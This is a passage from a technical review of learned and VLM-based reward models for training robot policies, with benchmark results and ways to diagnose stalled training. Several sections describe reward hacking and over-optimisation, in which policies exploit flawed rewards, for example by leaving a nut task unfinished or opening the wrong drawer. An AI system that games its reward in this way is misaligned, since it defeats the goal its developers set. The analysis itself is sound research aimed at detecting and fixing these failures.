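- **Better and worse runs.** Both videos have the same instruction, such as "open the drawer". A successful run beats a failed one, and where people have scored partial progress, the higher score wins.
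- **Swapped instructions.** One video shows a drawer opening and the other a ball moving. If the instruction is "open the drawer", the drawer video wins and every frame of the ball video gets a progress target of 0. Half of these pairs come from a single dataset, so that the model can't find the right video just by recognising the laboratory.
- **Rewound video.** The program plays part of a successful run forwards and then backwards, so the drawer opens and slides shut again. The ordinary forward clip wins, and the progress targets for the rewound clip fall as the drawer closes.

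Rewinding is older than Robometer. *Dream2Reward* (2026) credits it to ReWiND, a reward model trained on a few demonstrations, with rewound video in place of real failures.

The progress loss can't use most failed runs, because nobody has recorded how much progress the robot had made at each frame. These runs can still be used in comparisons, which require only knowing which of two runs was better.

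Liang and colleagues left out each type of pair in turn and tested the result on recordings from new real-world scenes:

| Pairs left out | Kendall's tau | Success-failure gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.643 | 0.320 |
| Better and worse runs | 0.585 | 0.235 |
| Swapped instructions | 0.560 | 0.260 |
| Rewound video | 0.480 | 0.150 |

Rewinding helped most, although it needs no failed runs and no extra annotation.

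Robometer's preference labels come from rules based on which run succeeded, which instruction belongs to which video, and which clip runs backwards. No AI judge chooses between the two videos. The results are therefore evidence for training on comparisons, but little evidence of how well AI preference labels work. Some AI judgement does enter through the source data, because about 6% of the recordings come from two datasets that contain VLM-made labels. In one of them, SOAR, a VLM had marked robot attempts as successes or failures, and a filter based on another VLM removed 45% of the recordings.

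### RoboReward, VLP and CLIFT

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues relied more on AI to label the data for RoboReward. They created failure examples for the training data as they had for their benchmark, by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. A VLM wrote the changed instructions. They trained RoboReward on about 45,000 graded episodes.

The five-grade scale was chosen after an experiment on three simulated tasks with three seeds each. Policies trained on learned progress scores improved nearly as fast as those trained on the ground-truth reward, whether the scores were continuous or had five levels. Policies trained on a learned success-or-failure reward did much worse. On a real robot, a policy trained on rewards from RoboReward 8B did better than one trained on rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but worse than one trained on rewards from people.

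*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to label pairs of runs instead of supplying the reward itself. The training data came from 45 Meta-World tasks. For each task, a scripted controller produced good runs and runs that stopped halfway through the task's stages, and random actions produced bad runs. Rules determined the labels. The better run wins if both match the instruction, the matching run wins if only one does, and two runs of the same task tie if the instruction belongs to another task. On a new task, the trained model replaces only the AI judge in the pipeline. It labels pairs of videos, and a new reward model or policy still learns from those labels.

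*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses both human judgments and AI-written rewards. It studied a humanoid robot on three tasks: packing a box, inserting a bottle into a carrier and passing a plate from one hand to the other. One expert compared 100 pairs of attempts. GPT-5.5 scored each attempt frame by frame, producing 12 possible reward sequences. A program then selected one sequence per attempt so that the total rewards agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible. Finally, a smaller VLM learned to reproduce the selected rewards, a step known as distillation.

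The expert's choices constrain these rewards only loosely. Two attempts with 12 candidates each make 144 combinations, and often at least one will give the expert's chosen attempt the higher total. The choice determines which total should be higher, but GPT-5.5 still determines how the reward is spread over the frames.

| Model | Source of the labels | Output on a task |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | Rules applied to recordings | Progress and success at every frame |
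| RoboReward | New instructions written by a VLM, shortened videos and some human scores | A grade from 1 to 5 for the attempt |
| VLP | Rules applied to 45 simulated tasks | Preference labels for new pairs |
| CLIFT's reward model | Human choices among rewards written by a VLM | A reward at every step |

After two rounds of collecting attempts and fine-tuning, CLIFT raised success from 93% to 100% on the box, from 70% to 98% on the bottle and from 53% to 96% on the plate, with 100 trials per task. One reward model served all three tasks, but all three were in its training data. The results show that related tasks can share a reward model, but they do not test whether the model transfers to an unseen task.

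### Unseen tasks in simulation

Liu and colleagues tested VLP on the five Meta-World tasks left out of its training: Button Press, Door Close, Drawer Close, Faucet Close and Window Open. Its labels agreed with a scripted oracle's 97.4% of the time. They then trained policies offline with 100 labels per task and five seeds. With a reward model and IQL, average success was 71.0% using VLP's labels and 62.9% using the oracle's. With the direct training method of Hejna and colleagues, average success was 83.8% using VLP's labels and 78.0% using the oracle's. These success rates come from the best stretch of training.

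The test tasks differ little from the training tasks. The robot and simulator are the same, and the training tasks include opening the door, drawer and faucet that the test tasks close. The advantage over the oracle is also based on very few labels. On Button Press, VLP agreed with the oracle on 93% of pairs, so only about seven labels in 100 differed, yet success rose from 72.6% with the oracle's labels to 90.1% with VLP's. Liu and colleagues suspect that the simulator's reward is a poor guide to the goal. Results from only 100 labels may also depend heavily on which pairs were labeled.

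Liu and colleagues also tried instructions that named the object's colour. Accuracy was 97.0% whether the colour was right or wrong. They count this as good generalisation, but it could also mean that the model ignores colour. That would be harmless with one drawer on the table, but not with a red drawer beside a blue one.

For Robometer, Liang and colleagues ran a controlled test in LIBERO. They trained on four of its task groups and tested on successful and failed runs from LIBERO-90, a group of 90 other tasks. The first version used only the progress and success losses on 1,709 successful demonstrations. The next added comparisons made from the same demonstrations, by swapping instructions and rewinding. The last also added 1,929 failed runs. They made the same three changes to the model trained on RBM-1M and tested it on new real-world scenes:

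| Training | Tau, LIBERO-90 | Success-failure gap, LIBERO-90 | Tau, new real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed runs | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.63 means that about 82% of pairs are in the right order, 0.74 means 87% and 0.92 means 96%.

Failed runs made the larger difference in LIBERO, while comparisons alone did in the real scenes. One likely reason is that Liang and colleagues created the LIBERO failures for both the training and the test tasks by replaying demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. A reward model could therefore learn what a noisy failure looks like and recognise it on a new task. Real robots fail in more varied ways, so the gain from 0.54 to 0.64 is probably a better guide to what failed runs add elsewhere.

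To test whether a reward model that ranks better also trains better policies, they trained soft actor-critic from scratch on two LIBERO-90 tasks, closing a top drawer and closing a microwave, with five seeds for each reward. With the reward model from the last row, the robot needed a quarter to half as many steps to learn as with a sparse reward. It also learned faster than with either of the other two versions of the model.

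Liang and colleagues chose these tasks because a sparse reward eventually brings success close to 100% on both, so they can compare learning speed. The experiment therefore shows that the learned reward can speed up learning on a task the robot would have mastered anyway, but not that it makes an otherwise impossible task learnable. The tasks also resemble some of the training tasks, since one of the training groups, LIBERO-10, includes putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it, and putting a mug in a microwave and closing it.

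### Real robots

The real-robot tests used the full Robometer without any further training. A Franka arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. The robot started with $\pi_0$, a general robot policy that turns random numbers into movements, guided by camera images and an instruction. The learning method, DSRL, leaves $\pi_0$ unchanged and trains a small policy to choose those numbers. The robot therefore learns to pick the better movements from those $\pi_0$ can already produce, which is much easier than learning from scratch.

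At each step, the reward was Robometer's progress score minus 1, so waiting near the goal could never earn a positive return. The episode ended when the predicted probability of success passed 0.6. Training lasted 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, and people only had to reset the scene.

A two-stage task asked the robot to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The reward model also decided when the first stage was complete. Liang and colleagues tested each policy in 20 trials. The 95% intervals below follow from the number of successes:

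| Task and reward | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, before training | 4 of 20 | 20% | 6–44% |
| Bowl, RoboReward 4B | 11 of 20 | 55% | 32–77% |
| Bowl, Robometer | 17 of 20 | 85% | 62–97% |
| Corn and lid, before training | 4 of 20 | 20% | 6–44% |
| Corn and lid, RoboReward 4B | 4 of 20 | 20% | 6–44% |
| Corn and lid, Robometer | 14 of 20 | 70% | 46–88% |

Training with Robometer clearly improved on the starting policy in both tasks. Its lead over RoboReward is less certain on the bowl task. If the two trained policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 8% of such tests. For the two-stage task, the figure is about 0.4%. These calculations account only for chance variation in the 20 trials. Liang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

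RoboReward's mistakes help explain the difference. While the robot was learning the bowl task, RoboReward marked 45 failures as successes and Robometer marked none. RoboReward often gave full marks for moving the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the error. In the corn task, it counted corn dropped near the pot as a success. But Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues designed RoboReward to grade finished attempts, and here it had to grade each attempt repeatedly as it unfolded. They also trained a larger version, which this experiment did not use.

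Robometer's training set, RBM-1M, includes many demonstrations from DROID, a dataset recorded with the type of arm used in the dish rack test and a similar camera arrangement. It also includes more than 12,000 recordings of policies attempting tasks on that set-up, most of them failures. The dish rack test is therefore mainly evidence of transfer to a new scene and new instructions.

A better test on a new robot used the SO-101, a small arm absent from RBM-1M. The arm learned two tasks, putting bread in an oven and putting a bowl on a plate, offline from a mix of successful and failed recordings. Policies trained with Robometer's reward succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. Liang and colleagues picked the best checkpoint and discount factor for every method, so the absolute success rates are probably too high, though all the methods had the same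 advantage.

*ProcVLM* (2026) reports that, on unfamiliar tasks, Robometer ordered the frames within a run less accurately than ProcVLM's own reward model. The test presented short groups of frames without their time order, whereas Robometer was trained on frames in sequence, which may explain part of the gap.

### Large Reward Models

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested their general reward models in the simulator ManiSkill3, which was not among the 24 sources of training data. They made three models from the same VLM. One compares the current frame with an earlier one, one estimates progress, and one judges completion. The labels came from the time order of frames in demonstrations.

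The starting policy succeeded 55.6% of the time. Further training raised this to 58.9% with the progress reward and 60.7% with the simulator's own reward. The same procedure gave 57.4% with Robometer's reward and 53.4% with RoboReward's.

These results are weak evidence of transfer. The "five seeds" are five evaluations of one trained policy, so they don't capture variation between training runs. Even without that variation, the 95% interval for the 3.3-point improvement runs from about -1 to 7.5 points. The ground-truth reward added only 5 points, which left little room to tell the methods apart. The comparison with Robometer is also uneven, because RBM-1M includes about 70,000 recordings from the ManiSkill simulator.

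The same progress model also scored 60 attempts by a real robot to open a drawer, and the policy then imitated the high-scoring attempts. Success rose from 28 of 60 trials to 37, a difference that could be due to chance. When the original VLM scored the attempts instead, success fell to 11 of 60. Because the policy learned by imitating selected attempts, these results don't show how well the reward would work in trial-and-error learning.

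### General VLMs without robot training

Liang and colleagues also compared Robometer with the kind of labels that RL-VLM-F uses. They gave GPT-5 mini the final frame from each of two attempts and asked which better met the goal. On recordings from new real-world scenes, GPT-5 mini correctly ordered 55.5% of pairs that differed in quality, compared with 82.5% for Robometer. However, Robometer had eight frames from each attempt, and an abstention counted as a miss. The test measured only labelling accuracy, so it doesn't show which method would train the better policy.

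Newer VLMs have closed this gap. With the describe-then-score method of Memmel and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon reached a tau of 0.73 and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.71 on the same recordings, compared with 0.64 for Robometer. Neither VLM had further training on robot data for this purpose. Four of this method's developers had also worked on Robometer.

Separating the description from the score was not enough. A describer that doesn't know the task may leave out the one object that matters. Memmel and colleagues therefore first have the VLM list the relevant and irrelevant objects in the scene, and give that list to the describer. In a test with Gemini 3.7 Flash, prompting with an explicit definition of success gave a tau of 0.56 without the separate description, 0.46 with it, and 0.63 with both the description and the object list.

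They also trained a real arm to put fruit in a bowl. The starting policy kept picking up an ice cream cone and succeeded 10% of the time. After about 90 minutes of training on the new reward, it succeeded every time. With TOPReward, which uses the probability that a VLM assigns to the answer "True", it succeeded 5% of the time. The experiment did not include Robometer.

A small trained model still has practical advantages. Memmel and colleagues' method describes the whole attempt at once, so it gives rewards only after the attempt ends, and each attempt requires two or more calls to a large model. The method also depends on what words can express, and a description such as "the drawer is nearly open" may fit several positions a few centimetres apart.

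A user can also fine-tune Robometer when its rewards are poor on a new set of tasks. Liang and colleagues did this with RoboFAC, a collection of about 10,700 recordings of robots succeeding and failing. Eight hours of training on one graphics card raised tau from 0.44 to 0.79. The same training on the original VLM gave only 0.07, so what Robometer had learned from other tasks helped even where its rewards were not good enough without fine-tuning.

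## Why success stalls or falls in long training

Training a policy for longer on a learned reward does not always improve it. In the six-task comparison where SPEAR did best, Wu and colleagues reported average success around the midpoint of the million-step runs (450,000 to 550,000 steps) and over the last tenth. Some policies did worse in the last tenth.

### Which drops exceed seed variation

These are the four largest drops, as success rates in percent with standard deviations over five seeds:

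| Method and task | Midpoint | End | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F, Window Open | 81.1 ± 2.7 | 69.2 ± 5.3 | -11.9 | -18 to -5 |
| RL-VLM-F, Soccer | 88.2 ± 7.9 | 75.4 ± 11.6 | -12.8 | -28 to +2 |
| SPEAR, Window Open | 94.3 ± 4.3 | 84.9 ± 5.7 | -9.4 | -17 to -2 |
| PEBBLE, Door Close | 91.0 ± 6.8 | 73.0 ± 11.5 | -18.0 | -32 to -4 |

The intervals are calculated from the standard deviations and treat the two periods as independent, although both come from the same five runs. The change within each run would give a better test, but Wu and colleagues report only the averages.

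The Soccer drop could be seed variation. The intervals for the other three drops exclude zero, but all four were singled out as the largest drops among 30 combinations of method and task. If success had not really changed in any of the 30, chance would still produce, on average, about one drop whose interval excludes zero, or slightly fewer. Three is more than that, so some of the decline is probably real, but no single drop would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for 30 comparisons.

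Averages can hide gains and losses on individual tasks. RL-VLM-F's overall success fell only slightly, from 65.3% to 65.1%, because losses on Window Open, Soccer and Door Close cancelled a rise from 11.3% to 33.9% on the drawer task.

PEBBLE learned from a scripted oracle's labels, so VLM mistakes cannot explain its drop in success on Door Close. The cause could be the reward model, the hand-written reward the oracle used to choose its labels, or the learning algorithm.

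A policy's success rate can fall during training even when the reward is correct. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the ground-truth success check in four Meta-World tasks. Success peaked at around 60 to 80% and then fell slightly. They suspect that off-policy learning is unstable when rewards are sparse. A small late decline is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is flawed.

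### Learned reward up, success at zero

The same researchers saw a much clearer failure on a task where the arm must pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B received a few frames of the attempt so far and output a reward of 1 if it classified the task as complete and 0 if not. The robot had two policies, one trained to imitate demonstrations and one learning by trial and error. At each step, both policies proposed an action, and the robot took the one with the higher estimated value.

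Over five runs, the robot's learned reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. This is reward hacking, which shows up as a growing gap between the learned reward and the success rate.

Gumbsch and colleagues also measured the VLM's mistakes on clips cut from three successful demonstrations. With the original instruction, it wrongly rewarded 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet in place, and correctly rewarded only 0.6% of those in which it was. At these rates, the arm receives about nine times as much reward per step before it finishes as afterwards, so it gets more reward by leaving the task undone. The trained policy may also have found positions that the VLM wrongly rewarded far more often than those in the demonstrations.

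False positives seem to do more damage than missed successes. In a can-moving task, the VLM's original instruction led it to reward every finished clip and 26.1% of the unfinished ones. A reworded instruction produced no false positives but missed 31.2% of the finished clips, and it trained a clearly better policy. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports a similar result for the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where agents given false-positive rewards did worse than agents given no reward for following instructions. False positives train the policy to repeat failed attempts, while a policy that misses a reward for one success may still earn it on a later attempt.

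The nut experiment used the VLM's yes-or-no answers directly as the reward, without comparisons or a trained reward model. It shows that a policy can exploit a flawed reward, but not how often this happens in methods like RL-VLM-F. Wu and colleagues do not report how the learned reward changed during training, so their results cannot show whether reward hacking caused the drops.

*Dream2Reward* measures the gap between reward and success near the end of training:

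$$H_{\text{late}} = \bar r - \bar s .$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average learned reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\bar s$ is the average success rate, both over the last quarter of the checkpoints. In the microwave-closing task, many checkpoints trained with an earlier reward model called Robo-Dopamine gained learned reward without getting closer to completing the task. The size of the gap depends on the rescaling, so its trend within one run is more informative than a comparison between reward models.

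In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in 40 tasks, most of them simulated. Their robots started from random movements and learned only from a model's estimates of progress. With GPT-5 estimating progress, the robot reached at least 50% success on 7 tasks. Most of the failures were reward hacking, with high predicted progress but little real success. With SOLE-R1, a model trained for this purpose, the robot reached that level on 24 tasks, and the failures more often had low predicted progress too.

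### Over-optimisation

In the nut experiment, the policy never succeeded. A flawed reward can also raise success at first and lower it later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As training continues to optimise the learned reward, a separate, trusted measure declines.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied it on a robot that must open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A common failure was to open the upper drawer further instead. They trained the same starting policy on different rewards and used the simulator to count both outcomes in 512 test attempts per trained policy. At the start, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% opened the wrong drawer. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

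| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth completion | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |

With RoboReward, the robot ended up opening the wrong drawer more often than the right one, even though all four runs looked good by success rate alone. The ground-truth run used the same starting policy, learner and amount of training, so the learned rewards caused the extra failures.

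The policies behaved much the same on a physical arm. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on ground truth in 10.0%.

Robometer had passed an ordinary accuracy test on the starting policy's attempts. When Luo and colleagues paired successes with failures of all kinds, Robometer scored the success higher in 85% of pairs. When they used only wrong-drawer failures, it did so in 54%. The overall figure was higher because most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise.

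The published recipe also uses Robometer to decide when an attempt has succeeded and can end. In a related set of drawer runs, this test passed 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-drawer failures.

A formula explains both the rise and the later fall. Suppose training maximises the learned reward but penalises the policy for moving away from where it started. The best policy then produces an outcome $c$ with probability

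$$p_k(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\,e^{k r_c}}{\sum_j p_0(j)\,e^{k r_j}},$$

where $p_0(c)$ is the starting probability, $r_c$ is the outcome's reward, and $k$ grows as the penalty weakens. The formula simplifies matters by giving every attempt with the same outcome the same reward. When $k$ is small, an outcome becomes more common if its reward is above the average over all attempts. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both pass that test when most other attempts score close to zero.

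When $k$ is large, the outcome with the highest reward takes over. Luo and colleagues had a second starting policy, for which Robometer gave successes an average of 0.63 and wrong-drawer failures 0.70. The average over all attempts was 0.34, which implies about 0.13 for the other failures. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

| Optimisation strength $k$ | Success | Wrong drawer | Average learned reward |
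|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 17% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 30% | 23% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 45% | 46% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 40% | 59% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 25% | 75% | 0.68 |

The success rate nearly doubles and then falls almost back to where it started, while the learned reward rises throughout. This fall can only happen if some kind of failure earns more reward than success. If successes earned the most reward, training would eventually eliminate all other behavior.

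The real runs from this policy stayed in the early part of the curve, where success rose 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures rose 3.8 points. A more restricted version of the experiment reached the later part. The robot could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences that steered an otherwise frozen policy, and with one learning algorithm, GRPO, success fell in both runs as wrong-drawer failures came to dominate. Over-optimisation is therefore one of the few causes of decline that researchers have demonstrated directly in simulated robots. Those runs used Robometer's success score as the reward, so attributing RL-VLM-F's drops to over-optimisation is an inference.

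Luo and colleagues traced the error to how Robometer processes the instruction. When they changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected whether a drawer opened, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. Tien and colleagues studied a related problem, causal confusion, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). A reward model with this problem relies on something that accompanies good behaviour in its training data but does not make the behaviour good.

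### New behaviour and missing labels

A reward model learns from the behaviour available when the labels were made, but a policy that keeps learning moves on to behaviour that no label covers. A reward model that still ranks old recordings correctly but makes mistakes on recent ones is a sign of this problem.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) used real robots to compare training with a reward model updated on the policy's latest attempts and training with a fixed one. With the same amount of data and policy training, the updated version had 8 to 12% higher success, and the gain was especially clear in conditions unlike the training data. This is good evidence that a fixed reward model can limit a policy's success, although it does not show that success falls during training.

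Reward hacking also depends on the range of behaviour in the reward model's training data. It increased substantially when Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 without real failed attempts, using only expert videos and versions with parts played backwards. Robots learned to hover near the target object or line up with it, and the model rewarded this as progress because its training data had few examples of robots reaching such a position and then failing.

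A run that uses up its query budget is also left with a fixed reward model. If this is the cause, the decline should begin some time after the last labelling session. Running out of queries cannot explain the drops in the table at the start of this section, because Wu and colleagues kept requesting 40 comparisons every 10,000 steps until the end. The clearest example of the problem is the Pong players that Christiano and colleagues trained only on early comparisons, but Pong is a video game. For robots trained on AI preference labels, the effect of running out of queries is still an inference.

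Useful labels can also become scarce even though the VLM is still being queried. A policy that nearly always opens the window produces many nearly identical images, and VLMs often abstain or make mistakes when comparing them. If the policy's behaviour hardly changes after the first 300,000 steps of a million-step run, then by the end 70% of the stored images come from that later period, and 49% of randomly drawn pairs compare two of them.

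Many of those pairs are still easy, because one image may show the start of an attempt and the other its end, but labels that separate a good finish from a slightly better one become scarce. A rising abstention rate would reveal the problem, and it is easy to log. Wu and colleagues measured how abstention varied with the distance between frames but did not report how it changed over training, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

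### A reward that keeps changing

Updating the reward model helps it keep up with the policy, but it also makes the critic's estimates of future reward out of date. Suppose an arm receives 0.5 per step for holding a window open, and the discount factor is 0.99. The correct long-run value is $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$. If the next update raises the reward for the same image to 0.6, the correct value becomes 60, so a change of 0.1 in the reward moves the critic's target by 10.

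The relabelling that Lee and colleagues introduced in PEBBLE replaces only the stored rewards. The critic's estimates still reflect the old rewards and take many training steps to adjust. Even if an update to the reward model raises every reward by the same amount, the critic may adjust faster for some states than for others, and it can rank actions wrongly in the meantime.

*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) shows theoretically that when robots learn from demonstrations with a reward that changes during training, the changes add both variance and bias to the value estimates. These errors could hinder training.

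The experimental evidence is weaker. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) tracked how much the predicted reward for each stored step changed between updates, for PEBBLE and a modified version of it. It used two simulated walking tasks with ten seeds each. Where the two methods' policies performed similarly, their rewards also varied by similar amounts. That fits the explanation, but a better reward model could be both steadier and more accurate.

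Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation too. RL-VLM-F, SPEAR and PEBBLE all retrain their reward models throughout the run, and all three had drops whose intervals exclude zero. Text2Reward uses a fixed program as its reward, and its success rose between the midpoint and the end on all six tasks. But its average at the midpoint was only 46.4%, so it had more room to improve, and a program differs from a learned reward in many other ways.

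A user can check for a changing reward by scoring the same few hundred images after every reward model update. If the images' ranking keeps changing, or if the critic's error jumps after each update and success dips soon afterwards, the changing reward is a plausible cause.

### A reward that is flat or wrong near the goal

*FuRL* (2024) calls VLM rewards "fuzzy" because they capture the general meaning of a scene but get some details wrong. With such a reward, an arm can learn to reach for a window handle but get no extra reward for pushing the window the last few centimetres. The learned reward and the success rate then both level off, whereas in reward hacking the learned reward keeps climbing.

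Schroeder and colleagues found many failures of this kind with SOLE-R1. The robot hovered near an object, tapped a handle repeatedly or grasped the same thing again and again, and the predicted progress stayed low. They reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause:

| Main cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
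| Could not tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Relied on things that merely looked close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Saw a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |

The 100 attempts were spread over all the methods, so the percentages for each model are based on few cases. The difference between SOLE-R1 and the general models is still large. A judge that scores cautiously can miss when a latch releases, so the robot gets no reward for the step it most needs to learn.

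A reward can also be wrong near the goal because the current image doesn't show whether the task was done correctly. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLongR*, give the example of putting an object in a drawer, where closing an empty drawer produces an image that looks like success. They took 180 correct demonstrations and paired each with a copy that had some stages in the wrong order. An existing reward model, ReWiND, scored the correct version higher in 55% of pairs, close to chance. Their own model, which has a memory of earlier parts of the attempt, scored it higher in 90%.

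Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their reward can favour staying in a high-progress state over finishing the task, because success ends the episode and stops further reward. If a robot stalls just short of the goal in such a set-up, it is worth checking the reward's zero point before blaming the VLM.

### Finding the cause by substitution

Several of these causes leave similar traces in a training log. To separate them, a user can save the whole run near its peak, including the policy, critic, replay buffer and reward model, and continue training from there in several copies. One copy continues unchanged, and each of the others has one part replaced:

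| Replacement | If success now holds | If success still falls |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth reward | The learned reward caused the fall | Suspect the learning algorithm |
| Oracle labels for the same pairs | The VLM's labels caused it | Suspect the reward model, its updates or the learning algorithm |
| Frozen reward model | The updates were disturbing the critic | Suspect errors already in the reward, or the learning algorithm |

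The ground-truth copy should come first because it separates the reward from other possible causes. Luo and colleagues' completion runs served this purpose for the drawer, though they started at the beginning of training. The stored rewards must also be recomputed, and success may dip briefly while the critic adjusts. If the ground-truth reward is a sparse success check, a modest decline may remain, as in the experiments by Gumbsch and colleagues.

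The oracle for the second copy should base its labels on real progress, such as how far the window has moved. An oracle based on the benchmark's dense reward would add that reward's own flaws. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* contains the nearest published label swap. Its policies learned offline, so the result shows how much wrong labels hurt performance but cannot explain a late decline.

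Freezing the reward model can also make success fall faster than it does in the unchanged copy. If that happens, the updates were keeping the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Given the variation seen on Window Open, five runs per copy would be enough to detect a 12-point difference, but not one of 3 or 4 points.

Relabelling fresh behaviour requires no further training. A user takes 100 pairs from the latest policy and 100 from an earlier stage, obtains correct answers from the simulator or a person, and compares them with the answers from the VLM and the reward model:

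- If the VLM is right and the reward model is wrong, the reward model probably lacks labels for the new behaviour.
- If both are wrong, more questions to the same VLM will not help.
- If the VLM mostly abstains, the images are too similar or the view hides the difference.

An accuracy of 80% measured on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 8 points, so this test can detect a fall from 90% to 70% but not from 85% to 80%. The sample should include near misses paired with real successes, because a random sample may contain very few such pairs.

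Luo and colleagues add a check on whole attempts. A person or program sorts a batch of the policy's attempts by outcome, and the reward model scores each one. If a type of failure has a higher average reward than the attempts it could replace, further training will probably make it more common. In the drawer task, they compare the failure's average with that of all attempts. In a task where the arm stacks one of two cubes, they compare it with the average for attempts that stack the correct cube.

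The check predicted the result correctly in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions came before training. In one arrangement of the cubes, it predicted that Robometer would favour the wrong cube, and wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. In two other arrangements, it predicted no such increase, and wrong-cube stacks disappeared. The batches contained 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run.

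Wu and colleagues did not run these substitutions, so the causes of the drops in their results remain unknown. Window Open would be a good first test, because success fell there for both RL-VLM-F and SPEAR and varied relatively little across seeds. If a copy of the RL-VLM-F runs switched to ground-truth reward at the midpoint and success stayed near 81%, the learned reward would be the cause of the drop. The copy with the learned reward frozen would then help show whether updates to that reward caused it.

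## Keeping a policy improving when the reward model is flawed

Once a user knows why a policy has stalled, the next question is what to change. If the VLM's labels are the problem, the most direct fix is to send doubtful pairs to a better labeller. Other faults call for other remedies:

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The learned reward is highest for something other than success | Potential-based shaping | A true success signal during training |
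| Failed attempts score like successes | Fine-tuning on failed attempts | Collecting and grading the failures |
| The VLM reports success too early | An instruction tuned on demonstrations | A few demonstrations, and more missed successes |
| Equivalent states get different rewards | Structure-aware fine-tuning | About twice the training time |
| Final images hide how the robot got there | The robot's path drawn on the image | A calibrated camera |

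### Potential-based shaping

RL-VLM-F trains the policy on the learned reward alone, so an error in that reward can change which behaviour is best. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, keeps the true reward and uses the learned score only to guide training.

The score of a state is called its potential, $\Phi(s)$. At each step, the robot receives the true reward plus

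$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over three steps, the discounted extra terms add up to

$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0 .$$

The middle terms cancel for any number of steps. The start term, $\Phi_0$, doesn't depend on what the robot does, but the end term does, so the potential must be zero whenever an episode ends. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, $-\Phi_0$, so the best policy under the true reward stays the best.

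Suppose a closed drawer has a potential of 0.1, a half-open one 0.4 and a nearly open one 0.8, with $\gamma = 0.9$. One arm opens the drawer in three steps and gets a true reward of 1 on the last. Another leaves it closed until time runs out:

| Extra reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer opened | 0.26 | 0.32 | -0.80 | -0.10 |
| Drawer left closed | -0.01 | -0.01 | -0.10 | -0.10 |

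The extra rewards add up to the same total, so the successful arm is still ahead by 0.81, the discounted value of its true reward. But the first pull now earns 0.26 immediately, which gives the critic a useful training signal long before the arm has ever opened the drawer.

If the potential at the end of the episode were not zero, an arm that ran out of time with the drawer nearly open would keep a bonus of $0.9^3 \times 0.8 = 0.58$ for a failed attempt.

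The discount factor inside $F_t$ matters too. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, analyse the simpler reward $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. Over a long run, its discounted total is

$$-\Phi_0 + (1-\gamma)\left(\Phi_1 + \gamma\Phi_2 + \gamma^2\Phi_3 + \dots\right).$$

The part in brackets rewards the robot for remaining in states with high estimated progress, so the robot may stay in a safe, nearly finished state instead of risking an attempt to finish. When Tan and colleagues removed the potential-based form, average success on three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, and the robot learned to reach states that were good enough and stay there.

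### VLM preferences as a potential

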